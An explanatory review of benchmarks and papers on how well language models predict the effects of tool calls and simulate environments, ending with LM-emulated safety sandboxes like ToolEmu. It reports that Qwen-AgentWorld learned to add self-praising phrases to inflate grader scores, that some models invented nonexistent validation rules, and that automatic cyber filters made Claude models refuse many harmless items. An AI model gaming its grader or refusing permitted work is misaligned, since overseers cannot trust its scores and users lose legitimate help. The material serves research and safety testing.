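One call in the benchmark checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all predicted the right reply and the same three of the five updates. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but predicted a time that was 34 seconds off, which counts as a failure.

No model can predict the exact time a tool will run, so this part of the test is unfair. Times and other values that the tool generates as it runs appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. But they don't explain the low scores, since leaving those failures out would raise GPT-5.4's data accuracy on such calls only from 19% to about 25%.

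Models more often overlooked records that a tool creates as a side effect. When they failed on calls with three or more changes, they left out new entries in 68–79% of the cases where the tool had added any. For example, a call that returns a piece of equipment updates four fields and adds a log entry. Four models predicted the same plausible status for the equipment, but that status appears nowhere in the tool's code. GPT-5.4 predicted all four fields correctly and included the log entry, but it had to guess the entry's key, which the tool generates only when it runs.

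The number of changes a call makes is only a rough guide to how hard they are to predict. One call blocked out ten consecutive days in a property's booking calendar, and six models predicted all ten changes. They only had to work out one pattern and repeat it. The password check makes five changes, but each needs its own inference.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,230 examples from other systems. It got the data right on 45.3% of the 400 calls, slightly more often than the best of the large models. It got the data right on 2% of the calls with five changes.

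### With reasoning switched on

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on, since reasoning before answering might help a model work through program code. On the 300 calls that changed data, the models predicted the data correctly 19–25% of the time, compared with 10–23% without reasoning. On calls that changed nothing, they again scored 99–100%.

The gap between the two kinds of call therefore remains. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which rose from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. Some models improved more at predicting replies. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 61% of the replies to state-changing calls, up from 12% without it, but its data accuracy rose only from 17% to 20%. The published results with reasoning aren't broken down by the number of changes, so we can't tell whether accuracy still falls as steeply from one change to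 five.

### Rules that don't exist

A model can also misjudge whether a tool will accept a call. In one of the benchmark's cases, the call submits three wildlife observations by three different observers. The tool accepts them and creates three records.

DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject all three observations as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although their timestamps are about 11.6 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that it would reject them for invalid latitudes. The latitudes, such as 38.75, are valid, and the tool's code contains no rule excluding them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 correctly predicted that the tool would add three observations, but gave wrong values in the records. Claude, for instance, made up observer identifiers and times.

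An agent that relied on the first four models' predictions would skip a call that would have worked, while one that relied on the other two models' predictions would make the call but then be wrong about what it had stored.

The invented rules are reasonable, since many real databases check for duplicates and impossible coordinates. The models seem to have predicted what such tools usually do, even though they had this tool's code. In another case, a call marks a task as completed, and the data supplied to the models lists the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the call would return an error because the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro because another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 because the task didn't exist.

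These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models invent a reason for failure. A newer, larger benchmark gives a better idea.

### Predicting from the history alone

An agent rarely has a tool's source code or a full copy of the data. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) gave models only the earlier actions and replies in a session and one final action, then asked them to predict the reply to that action. Its 1,632 items come from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue. As in EnvSimBench, the actions were not the models' own.

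GlobeBench scores a single response and doesn't compare the data behind it, but the right response often depends on data that the model has to track through the session. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a crafting action would succeed. The prediction was sensible for the action alone, but the player had already used up a quota set eleven turns earlier.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 20 models, getting 49.57% of items correct. Grok 4.6 followed with 28.13%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.35% and Qwen 3.8 Max with 25.31%. The lowest score was 2.45%, and there were 631 items that no model solved.

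The scores of four Claude models are a poor measure of how well they predict, because refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 items and Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309, nearly all because of automatic filters against cyber misuse, which can also block harmless work. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 44.93% of the items it answered, but this figure can't be compared with other models' scores because the items it answered may have been easier.

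Fixed rules grade responses that clearly match or contradict the real one, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges the rest. On 130 borderline cases, Terra's verdicts matched a provisional reference verdict 79% of the time. Terra and the top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, both come from OpenAI, but Saban and colleagues hid which model had written each response. Astra's 21-point lead is probably too large for judging errors to explain.

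The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results, because they work for Patronus AI, whose simulator, the Digital World Model, is one of the 20 models tested. It came second to last, with 5.21%, so the results don't make the company's product look good. Qwen-AgentWorld, the other model trained specifically to simulate environments, scored 14.46%.

### How far a change reaches

Saban and colleagues labelled the items by impact radius, or how far the effects of the final action spread. At the lowest level, the action changes nothing. At the second, it changes one thing that it names, and at the third, several things that it names. At the highest, it changes at least one thing that it doesn't name. A call that deletes a meeting by its identifier would be at the highest level if it also released the meeting room.

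Averaged over the 20 models, success was 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it changed something not named in the action. Most of the labels at the highest level weren't measured, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears that models can't foresee knock-on effects. For 953 of the 977 items at that level, the program that generated the item also assigned its label. For the other 24, Saban and colleagues compared the data before and after the action. The table separates the two kinds of label.

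| What the action changes | All items: number | Success | Measured: number | Success | Assigned: number | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 552 | 43.5% | 552 | 43.5% | 0 | – |
| One thing it names | 33 | 27.1% | 18 | 49.2% | 15 | 0.7% |
| Several things it names | 59 | 27.5% | 44 | 36.9% | 15 | 0% |
| Something it doesn't name | 977 | 5.1% | 24 | 51.9% | 953 | 3.9% |

Among the items with measured labels, the 24 with the widest impact had the highest success rate. The fall to 5.10% therefore comes from the other 953, but 24 items are too few to show that wide effects are easy to predict. Five of the generating programs made items at both the lowest and highest impact levels. Within the same program, the items with the widest impact scored 12 points higher.

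Almost all of the 953 are what Saban and colleagues call synthetic long-horizon audits. A program generates a long session, and the final action requests a detailed report that depends on events throughout the session. In one audit, weighted votes determine whether each of a series of requests is allowed. The weights depend on a number that the session sets or changes 49 times but never prints. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number was 89 and judged the first request correctly. Grok 4.6 got 262, applied the formulas correctly to that wrong number, and refused a request that it should have allowed. GPT-6 Astra solved 56 of the 76 audits of this kind, while the other 19 models averaged 0.3%.

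The audits are hard because they are long, they depend on values the model has to compute itself, and a single wrong value anywhere in the report counts as failure. The 5.10% therefore measures how badly models do on a long bookkeeping task. The most direct test of knock-on effects is a set of 32 items in which an action is followed by a read that shows what else the action changed. Models solved 38% of these on average, about twice their average on the whole benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra solved 26 of the 32.

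The same problem affects reach-back, the number of turns between the final action and the earlier event that determines the right answer. Average success was 42% when that event was at most 40 turns back and 11% when it was further away. The difference disappears among items made by the same program, where the more distant items scored 1.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 5.2. But this comparison mostly covers distances up to about 300 turns. The audits that reach back 720 turns or more have no short counterparts, so their length could still make them harder.

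### Wrong values and wrong outcomes

Most wrong predictions in GlobeBench look like proper responses. In 53% of the failures where a model gave an answer, at least one value contradicted the real response. Another 23% had no wrong values but left out fields or added extra ones. The remaining 24% had no fields to compare, as with game outcomes described in prose. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often got a value wrong, while closed models more often left out or added fields.

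Models predicted outcomes much better when the action failed. On the 155 items where the environment returned an error or blocked the action, average prediction success was 53%, compared with 16% on the 1,477 items where the action went through. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 45%, respectively. These figures are grouped by actual rather than predicted outcome, so they don't directly measure how reliable a predicted error is.

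Models predicted an error in only 1.21% of cases where the action succeeded, so their success when an error occurs does not seem to come from predicting errors too readily. Predicting success for an action that failed was more common, at 6.58%. In the wildlife example, four models expected an error from a call that worked. That mistake was rare in GlobeBench, although the two benchmarks use different models and tools.

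The models correctly predicted 1,648 errors and wrongly predicted about 360, so by a rough estimate, at least 80% of their error predictions were right. The true share is probably higher, because predictions of a failure that got only its details wrong should also count as right.

The gap between failed and successful actions also depends on item type. Nearly all of the 155 failed actions are in items that change no data, and more than half come from one program that swaps a real identifier for one that doesn't exist. To predict the result of such a swap, a model only has to notice that the named file or record is missing. Predicting the result of a successful action may require getting every value right in a long response. When Saban and colleagues compared failures and successes from the same generating programs, the gap shrank from 37 points to less than five.

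### Effects the agent is never shown

A model can in principle work out the result of a call if it has the code or a complete enough history, but in the software that large companies run, an agent may have neither. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. The agent can't see the installation's more than 4,000 business rules, which are small programs that run when a record changes, or its 55 workflows, which carry out longer sequences of steps.

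In the paper's main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that now requires more clearance than the employee has. The tool reports success for both assignments, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

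The benchmark, from early 2026, has 234 tasks. In 67 of them, the model receives a sequence of actions and predicts the changes that the system will log. In another 67, it sees the changes and infers the action. In 50 more, it sees a recorded sequence in which hidden workflows lead to a broken rule, and it has to name the rule and the action responsible. In the last 50, the model carries out a task itself.

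Gupta and colleagues score predicted changes by intersection over union (IoU), the number of changes that the prediction and the log have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

IoU = |predicted ∩ real| / |predicted ∪ real|.

A predicted change counts as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all match those of an actual change. Suppose an action makes ten changes, and a model predicts four, three of them correctly. Together, the two lists contain eleven different changes, so the score is 3/11, or 27%. Unlike EnvSimBench's exact match, this rule gives partial credit, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

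The models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 30%, and even the best almost never predicted every change. They tended to predict the obvious change and miss the ones that followed from it. For example, a model might predict that a new support request would appear in the table of requests but not that the system would also write to a table of performance statistics. A single update can cause many changes, and one example in the paper produced 88 log entries in four tables.

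According to Gupta and colleagues, 73.5% of errors came from confusing readable names with the system's internal identifiers. A model that correctly predicts who will receive a request but writes the person's username instead of their internal identifier gets no credit for that change. The low scores therefore depend on both how well a model foresees an effect and how well it writes that effect in the system's notation.

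When the agents carried out the tasks themselves, they completed more of them without breaking a rule if they could see what their actions had changed. With only the tools' replies, GPT-5.1 reached the goal in 22% of the 50 tasks, but did so without breaking a rule in only 2% (one task). Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 32%, and did so without breaking a rule in 4%. When Gupta and colleagues showed the agents a log of every database change after each action, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose to 14% for GPT-5.1 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were now reading about effects that had already happened rather than predicting them, yet they still broke a rule or missed the goal in most tasks.

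### Reading the rules

If a tool call's effects follow from rules stored in the system, an agent could predict them by reading the rules before it acts. Another approach is to train a model on records of past actions to learn what usually follows. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, May 2026) compares the two approaches. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, so they had access to the workings of the company's platform but also an interest in how agents use it.

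For the comparison, they built CascadeBench, which uses the same scoring method as World of Workflows but has invented database tables that no model could have seen in training. They removed internal identifiers, timestamps and other bookkeeping fields from the correct answers. This avoids much of the confusion over names, so a low score is better evidence that a model failed to foresee the effects. The trained versions are three open models that they fine-tuned on recorded ServiceNow actions and the changes that followed. The table gives the IoU scores in percent. On World of Workflows, the models didn't receive the rules.

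| Model | CascadeBench, without rules | CascadeBench, with rules | World of Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 41.8 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 41.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 10.6 | 50.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.1 | 39.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained | 9.7 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
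| Gemma 4 31B | 9.9 | 38.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained | 12.2 | 41.3 | 31.7 |

On CascadeBench, supplying the rules raised the untrained models' scores by 28–32 points, while training without the rules raised them by less than three. Combining the two can help, since the best score, 50.9%, came from a trained model that had the rules, but the other two trained models gained little over their untrained versions.

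CascadeBench is an unfavourable test for training, because its invented tables make past experience of a real system less useful. On World of Workflows, which runs on ServiceNow, training added 9–11 points. A company that trained a model on the history of its own installation might gain more, at least until someone changed the rules. The large commercial models also did much better on World of Workflows than on CascadeBench when they weren't given the rules, perhaps because they had learned about ServiceNow's standard tables from public documentation. Scores also depend on the details of the test, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 35.6% in this study but below 30% in the original one.

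The experiment was also easier than real use, because the researchers put the relevant rules in the prompt, while a real agent would have to find them among thousands. Nair and colleagues propose an agent that queries the system's configuration to find the rules, and looks up further rules, tables or records when the first ones suggest a chain of effects. It then predicts the action's result without running it. They report that such agents lose less accuracy than trained models when the configuration changes.

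Even when given the relevant rules, the untrained models scored only about 40%. They scored 58–62% when they only had to name the right tables and fields, so many of their errors were wrong values in the right places. Similarly, models in EnvSimBench often failed to work out what a tool would do even when they had its code. Some effects are also hard to find by reading the rules, because they depend on the order in which the platform runs competing rules, which the stored configuration doesn't fully determine.

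## Prediction over several steps, and models trained to simulate

In the tests of web pages and tool calls, each prediction started from what had really happened so far. In a rollout, each prediction builds on the one before, so mistakes can compound. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, June 2024) gave an early estimate of how quickly such mistakes add up. It tested how well GPT-4 predicted the results of actions in 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks, such as filling a cup at a sink. GPT-4 received the complete state of the game, the action and, in most versions of the test, the game's rules.

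The games supplied 76,369 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and the test used 2,954 of them. On transitions that changed something, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It got up to 77.1% right when tested only on an action's direct effects, such as a tap turning on, but at most 49.7% right on changes the game then made by itself, such as a cup filling with water. On a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half right, four of the paper's authors averaged 80%.

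### Ten correct steps

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability q, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting k steps in a row right is q^k. GPT-4 got single steps right 59.9% of the time, so its chance of getting ten in a row right would be 0.599^10, or about 0.6%. Accuracy also falls quickly for much better models. A model that is right 95% of the time per step would get ten in a row right only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance would be 90% for ten steps and 60% for fifty.

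Wang, Todd and colleagues calculated the 0.6% rather than measuring it, since every prediction in their test started from the true state. One-step accuracy still applies to a rollout until its first mistake, because the predicted states match the true ones until then. But the calculation is only valid if mistakes at different steps are also independent. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps. If the same 5% of rollouts contain all the mistakes, the other 95% are entirely correct. If no rollout contains more than one mistake, half contain a mistake. The chance of ten correct steps can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With GPT-4's one-step accuracy of 59.9%, it can be anywhere from zero to 59.9%.

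GPT-4's mistakes probably clustered in certain games. It handled most simple on/off properties well, and its errors were mostly in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings. It would then make mistakes at more steps in a game about heating water than in one about switches. Its true accuracy over ten steps was therefore probably above 0.6%, but these results don't show by how much.

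The calculation also treats every mistake as permanent. If a model wrongly predicts that a door is open and the agent's next action is to close it, the predicted state becomes correct again. Let e be the chance that a step introduces a mistake into a correct state, and r the chance that a step repairs an incorrect one. The probability c_k that the state is right after k steps then follows

c_{k+1} = (1 − e) · c_k + r · (1 − c_k).

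With e = 5% and no repairs, c_10 is 60%, as before. With r = 20%, c_10 is 81%, and accuracy never falls below 80% however long the rollout. In real rollouts, however, a model that starts from a wrong state may make further mistakes more often.

Many mistakes don't affect the task. If an agent is filling a cup, its rollout can be wrong about the stove without doing any harm. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a bound on the practical damage from errors, measured as the gap between the reward a plan earns in the model and in the real environment. The gap grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and the error per step, so performance declines much more gently than in GPT-4's ten-step figure.

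### Feeding predictions back

Wang, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) directly tested what happens when a model builds on its own predictions. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, they trained language models to predict observations up to 20 actions ahead in text games, and up to 10 ahead in a simulated science laboratory and a business simulation. The models received the list of future actions, so they didn't have to guess what the agent would do.

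One version makes an ordinary rollout. A second predicts the final state directly from the starting state and the list of actions. In the third, which the researchers propose, the model lists the changes from every action in a single pass, and an ordinary program applies them to the starting state. The program copies all other facts forward, so the model can't corrupt those facts by rewriting them.

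To keep the difficulty constant, models in the test predict the same observation from different distances. A model might predict the observation after the thirtieth action starting from the twenty-ninth, and again from the twentieth. Ten steps ahead, the proposed version beat the best model that worked from the raw history by 12.3% in the laboratory and 9.3% in the business simulation. These gains are relative, so a laboratory score of 50 would rise to about 56.

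Wang, Gao and colleagues also inserted a false fact into the starting state. The false fact stayed in the rollout when the model fed its predictions back in as input, but its effect faded when the model wrote all the changes in one pass. Whether errors persist therefore depends partly on how the system uses the model, which q^k does not account for.

The researchers also varied the future actions to test whether the predictions changed accordingly. Only their own version passed. The other versions' predictions either didn't change or changed in the wrong direction. A model that fails this test can't help an agent choose between actions, a problem Gu and colleagues also encountered when WebDreamer simulated several steps ahead.

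Searching through many imagined plans makes simulation errors more dangerous. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a planner may pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose 20 plans would all fail, and the simulator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting success for each. There is then a 64% chance that it wrongly predicts success for at least one, and the planner will choose such a plan.

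### Looking at the real result

An agent that acts one step at a time can avoid most of this accumulation. After each action, it reads the real result and bases its next prediction on that. With a 5% error rate, it should expect one wrong prediction in every 20 steps, no matter how long the task is.

This correction covers only what the agent observes, so hidden changes like those in World of Workflows still leave it with a wrong belief. The correction also comes too late for an action that can't be undone.

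### Simulators trained on recordings

Much recent work tries to reduce the error per step by training models on recorded interactions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., December 2025) tested this in five text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools). The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recordings from each environment, mostly of GPT-4o doing the tasks.

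Their fidelity test covers one step. The model is given the true history and the next action, and must predict the environment's exact reply and whether the task is now complete.

The test of consistency covers whole tasks. An agent first attempts the task with the trained model standing in for the environment, so each of its actions depends on simulated replies. The researchers then replay the same actions in the real environment and check whether they complete the task. The consistency ratio divides the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start:

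consistency ratio = success when replayed / success in the real environment.

The table gives one-step accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw three examples, and for the trained Qwen model. The remaining columns show average results for seven agents that used the trained Qwen model as their environment. All figures except the ratios are percentages.

| Environment | One step: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One step: trained Qwen | Success: real | Success: simulated | Success: replayed | Ratio |
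|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | – | – | – | – |

Training made a 7-billion-parameter model far more accurate than the large commercial models, but part of the gap comes from familiarity with how the environment phrases its replies. GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld with no examples and 49% with three. Three examples can't teach it much science, so it mostly learned the phrasing from them. The trained model had thousands of examples to learn this from. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, which an agent predicting its own next step wouldn't have. This description could include the contents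 of closed drawers.

The TextWorld results show that multiplying one-step accuracy over several steps can be badly misleading. At 70.6% accuracy per step, a model would give ten exact replies in a row 3% of the time, yet the replayed actions succeeded almost as often as actions chosen in the real game. Li and colleagues note that several wordings can describe the same state in TextWorld, so many of the replies counted as wrong were good enough to act on.

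But the ratio compares only success rates, so a high ratio doesn't show that the simulated states were right. To judge whether a plan will work, it is more useful to compare success in the simulation with success on replay. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task in the simulation, but only 69% of its action sequences worked in the real game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem in SciWorld, where it succeeded in 46% of simulated tasks and 58% of replays. In at least 12% of the tasks, therefore, the simulation showed a failure although the actions worked.

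### When consistency fell

WebShop had the lowest ratio by far. A simulator can learn what a shop's buttons do, but it would need to know the catalogue to predict search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollout with a single real observation, the search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Consistency also depended on the agent. The recordings came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents made moves that GPT-4o rarely made, so the simulator's training data had few examples of what those moves led to. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. A smaller experiment in SciWorld compared training on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o with training on 4,000 recordings split between four agents. The mixture raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. It didn't help the four agents that supplied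 the recordings, whose average ratio went from 0.81 to 0.79.

Records of a competent agent's work contain few examples of what follows a serious mistake. A simulator trained on them will therefore tend to be least accurate on the unusual actions that most need checking for harm.

Li and colleagues did find the simulator useful for preventing irreversible mistakes. In WebShop, placing an order ends the task, and the agent can't undo it. They let the agent simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four such checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, GPT-5's from 51% to 54% and GPT-4o's from 29% to 34%. All seven agents improved, but allowing more checks didn't reliably help. With a limit of 50, GPT-5 gained only half a percentage point.

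### Training against the true outcome

Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate recorded replies word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes several predictions, a program scores each one against the true outcome, and training makes the better ones more likely. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the same text games on which GPT-4 had done poorly, using a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

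| Model | State unchanged | State changed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement, right-or-wrong reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

GPT-4's score on changed states is 51.6% here, rather than 59.9%, because in this version of the test GPT-4 listed only the changes. Reinforcement learning with the simple reward added 34.7 points on unchanged states and 8.9 on changed ones. The small model nearly matched GPT-4 overall, but most of its gain came from recognising when nothing happens. The overall scores imply that the state stays the same in 59% of the test cases, so a program that always predicted "no change" would score about 59%, more than the model trained with the simple reward.

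Wu and colleagues faced this trade-off during training. In more than 85% of their training examples, the state did not change. Keeping more of these examples improved accuracy on unchanged states but reduced it on changed ones, so they discarded most of them. The training and test examples come from the same 31 games, so even the 33.8% result is for rules the model had encountered in training.

They also trained the model on part of the web data that Chae and colleagues had collected. Its F1 score for listing exactly which page elements would change rose from 50% to 65%. F1 is high only if the list contains most of the real changes and few false ones. An agent that used the predictions to choose its actions solved 14.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 12.1% when the predictor was trained by imitation alone.

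### A model trained on its own actions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most papers to testing how well a model predicts the results of its own actions. The researchers let a model act in an environment, recorded what followed each action, and trained the same model to predict those results. They used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B in τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer service by calling tools and talking to a simulated customer.

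The reward measures similarity of meaning rather than exact wording. A separate model turns the predicted and real texts into lists of numbers, and the prediction earns the reward if the lists are close enough. A predicted tool reply can look very similar to the real one even when an important field is missing, so for tool replies the reward counts overlapping words instead.

On 512 unseen examples per environment, the share of predictions that earned the full reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ²-Bench. Because a model can learn to earn a reward without making better predictions, two people also judged 400 predictions without knowing which came from the trained models. They accepted a prediction only if it contained everything important for the task.

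| | Before, by reward | After, by reward | Before, by people | After, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.8% | 76.2% | 11% | 67% |
| τ²-Bench | 18.9% | 73.8% | 13% | 61% |

The trained models scored 9 and 13 points lower under human judgement than under the reward, but most of the improvement remains. Each human-judged score is based on 100 predictions, so the margin of error after training is about nine or ten points.

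The paper gives an example of the remaining errors. The agent's task was to put a knife on a side table, and it considered going to a countertop. The trained model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It actually held butter knives, forks, a spatula and other kitchen items, but no ordinary knife. The prediction was reasonable for a kitchen, but the model hadn't seen this countertop and couldn't have learned its contents from training.

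The τ²-Bench results also don't measure whether the model can predict specific values. To stop the model from memorising customers' details, the researchers replaced the values in the tools' replies with descriptions of their type. The model had to predict that a reply would contain a customer's name, for instance, but not which name. Wrong values were among the most common failures in EnvSimBench and GlobeBench.

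Training the models to predict outcomes also improved how they acted, although it never rewarded them for completing a task. In τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, and the agent's success rate rose from 32% to 39%. In ALFWorld, success rose from 13% to 33%. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the same models on the same data to reproduce the environment's responses word by word, success in ALFWorld dropped to 3%.

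### Qwen-AgentWorld

The largest project of this kind is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains: software tools, web search, the command line, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models reason before they predict the environment's next response.

The accompanying benchmark tests 2,170 predictions. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real reply and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The output of a calculation must match exactly, but times and process numbers only have to be plausible, which avoids the unfair failures over timestamps in EnvSimBench. The score is the average grade rescaled to 0–100, not the percentage of correct predictions.

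A second set of tests uses programs to check specific points. Some check that the model predicts an error message when it should, such as when the agent tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. Others check consistency across turns, for example whether a file the agent wrote early on has the right contents when the agent reads it later. Still others check whether the model follows instructions about what to simulate, such as a full disk.

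| Model | Graded by GPT-5.2 | Checked by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| The same model before this training | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| The same model before this training | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 | 66.2 |

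The large model leads the graded test by less than half a point. In the checks by programs, it ranks fourth of these models, nearly six points behind GPT-5.4, although the paper's text calls it second. The difference matters because the training reward used the same five grading criteria as the benchmark. During development, the model learned to add phrases praising its own output, which raised its grades without improving its predictions. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on checks by programs. The model's first place is not credible, but the gains over the untrained versions are, because they appear on both measures.

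Web search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best grade of 37.8, compared with about 70 for software tools. This agrees with the WebShop result, since in both cases the reply depends on content that the model can't work out from the action. Training lowered the large model's score on the programs' checks for search from 63.5 to 59.0.

Neither test measures how errors accumulate, because every prediction starts from the real history, even late in a long session. A model passes the consistency check if its predictions match the true file contents in that history, but in a rollout they would have to match contents that the model had itself predicted.

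### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

The highest scores come from models tested in the same environments that their training data came from. A 99.9% score in ALFWorld shows that a small model can learn one household simulator almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence of how well that model would do with software it had never seen.

Some of what these models learn transfers to new settings. Li and colleagues tested their ALFWorld simulator on new layouts and new types of room, and agents succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment. The rules for opening drawers and picking up objects were the same as in training. Dreamer-7B also helped an agent on websites that it had not been trained on, where links and menus work in much the same way as on other sites.

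*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested transfer between less similar environments by giving a 35-billion-parameter model reinforcement learning on the command line alone. The model's grade rose by 14 points on the command line, 12 on web search, 11.5 on programming projects and five on software tools. The paper presents this as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and command-line practice can't teach a model what a search engine will return, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader rewards.

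Training alone has helped very little when the rules are new, as with the invented database tables of Nair and colleagues. On GlobeBench, which was not designed by Alibaba or any other developer of the leading models, Qwen-AgentWorld scored 14.46%, lower than several general-purpose models not specially trained as simulators. GlobeBench requires details that a lenient grader wouldn't, so this score can't be compared with the 58.7. The score also doesn't show whether the training helped, which would require a comparison with the same model before training.

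## Sandboxes in which a language model plays the tools

Researchers can score a simulator such as Qwen-AgentWorld against recordings of the environment it imitates. Safety testers often have no such recordings, because they want to know what an agent would do with somebody's bank account or front door without giving it access to either. One solution is an emulated sandbox, in which the agent makes tool calls as usual but a language model invents the replies. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to play the tools.

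### How ToolEmu works

ToolEmu tests whether an agent causes harm while trying to help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the users in ToolEmu mean well but leave something important out of their instructions, and that the agent can cause serious damage if it guesses what is missing. The tools cover areas such as bank transfers, patient records, smart locks and traffic control.

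A test proceeds as follows:

1. The tester writes a specification of each tool, saying what it does, what input it takes and what it returns. There is no working program behind it.
2. The tester writes a test case, which contains the user's instruction and notes on what the instruction leaves out, what could go wrong and which actions would be risky.
3. The agent reads the instruction and makes a tool call.
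4. The emulator, a language model, reads the specification, the history and the call, and writes a reply. The agent then makes its next call.
5. When the agent has finished, another use of a language model, the evaluator, reads the trajectory and grades it for safety and helpfulness.

In its standard mode, the emulator generates an ordinary result. In its adversarial mode, it also receives the notes on the risks and generates circumstances in which the agent is more likely to fail. *SafeAgent* (2025) is a later system with the same two modes. For example, its adversarial simulator has to fill a file called "manuscript.txt" with something sensitive, such as confidential data, when an agent opens it.

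In an invented case of this kind, a user tells an agent, "Maria is cleaning on Friday. Give her access to the house." The instruction doesn't say when the access should end, and the tester's notes list permanent access and access for the wrong person as risks. The agent requests the lock's contact list. A standard emulator might return one Maria, while an adversarial one might return two, including a former tenant whose access the owner cancelled last month. The agent picks the former tenant and leaves the end date blank, and the emulator replies that access is now active. The evaluator gives a low safety grade because the former tenant can now open the door at any time. It grades helpfulness separately, since an agent that refused to act would be safe but wouldn't help the user.

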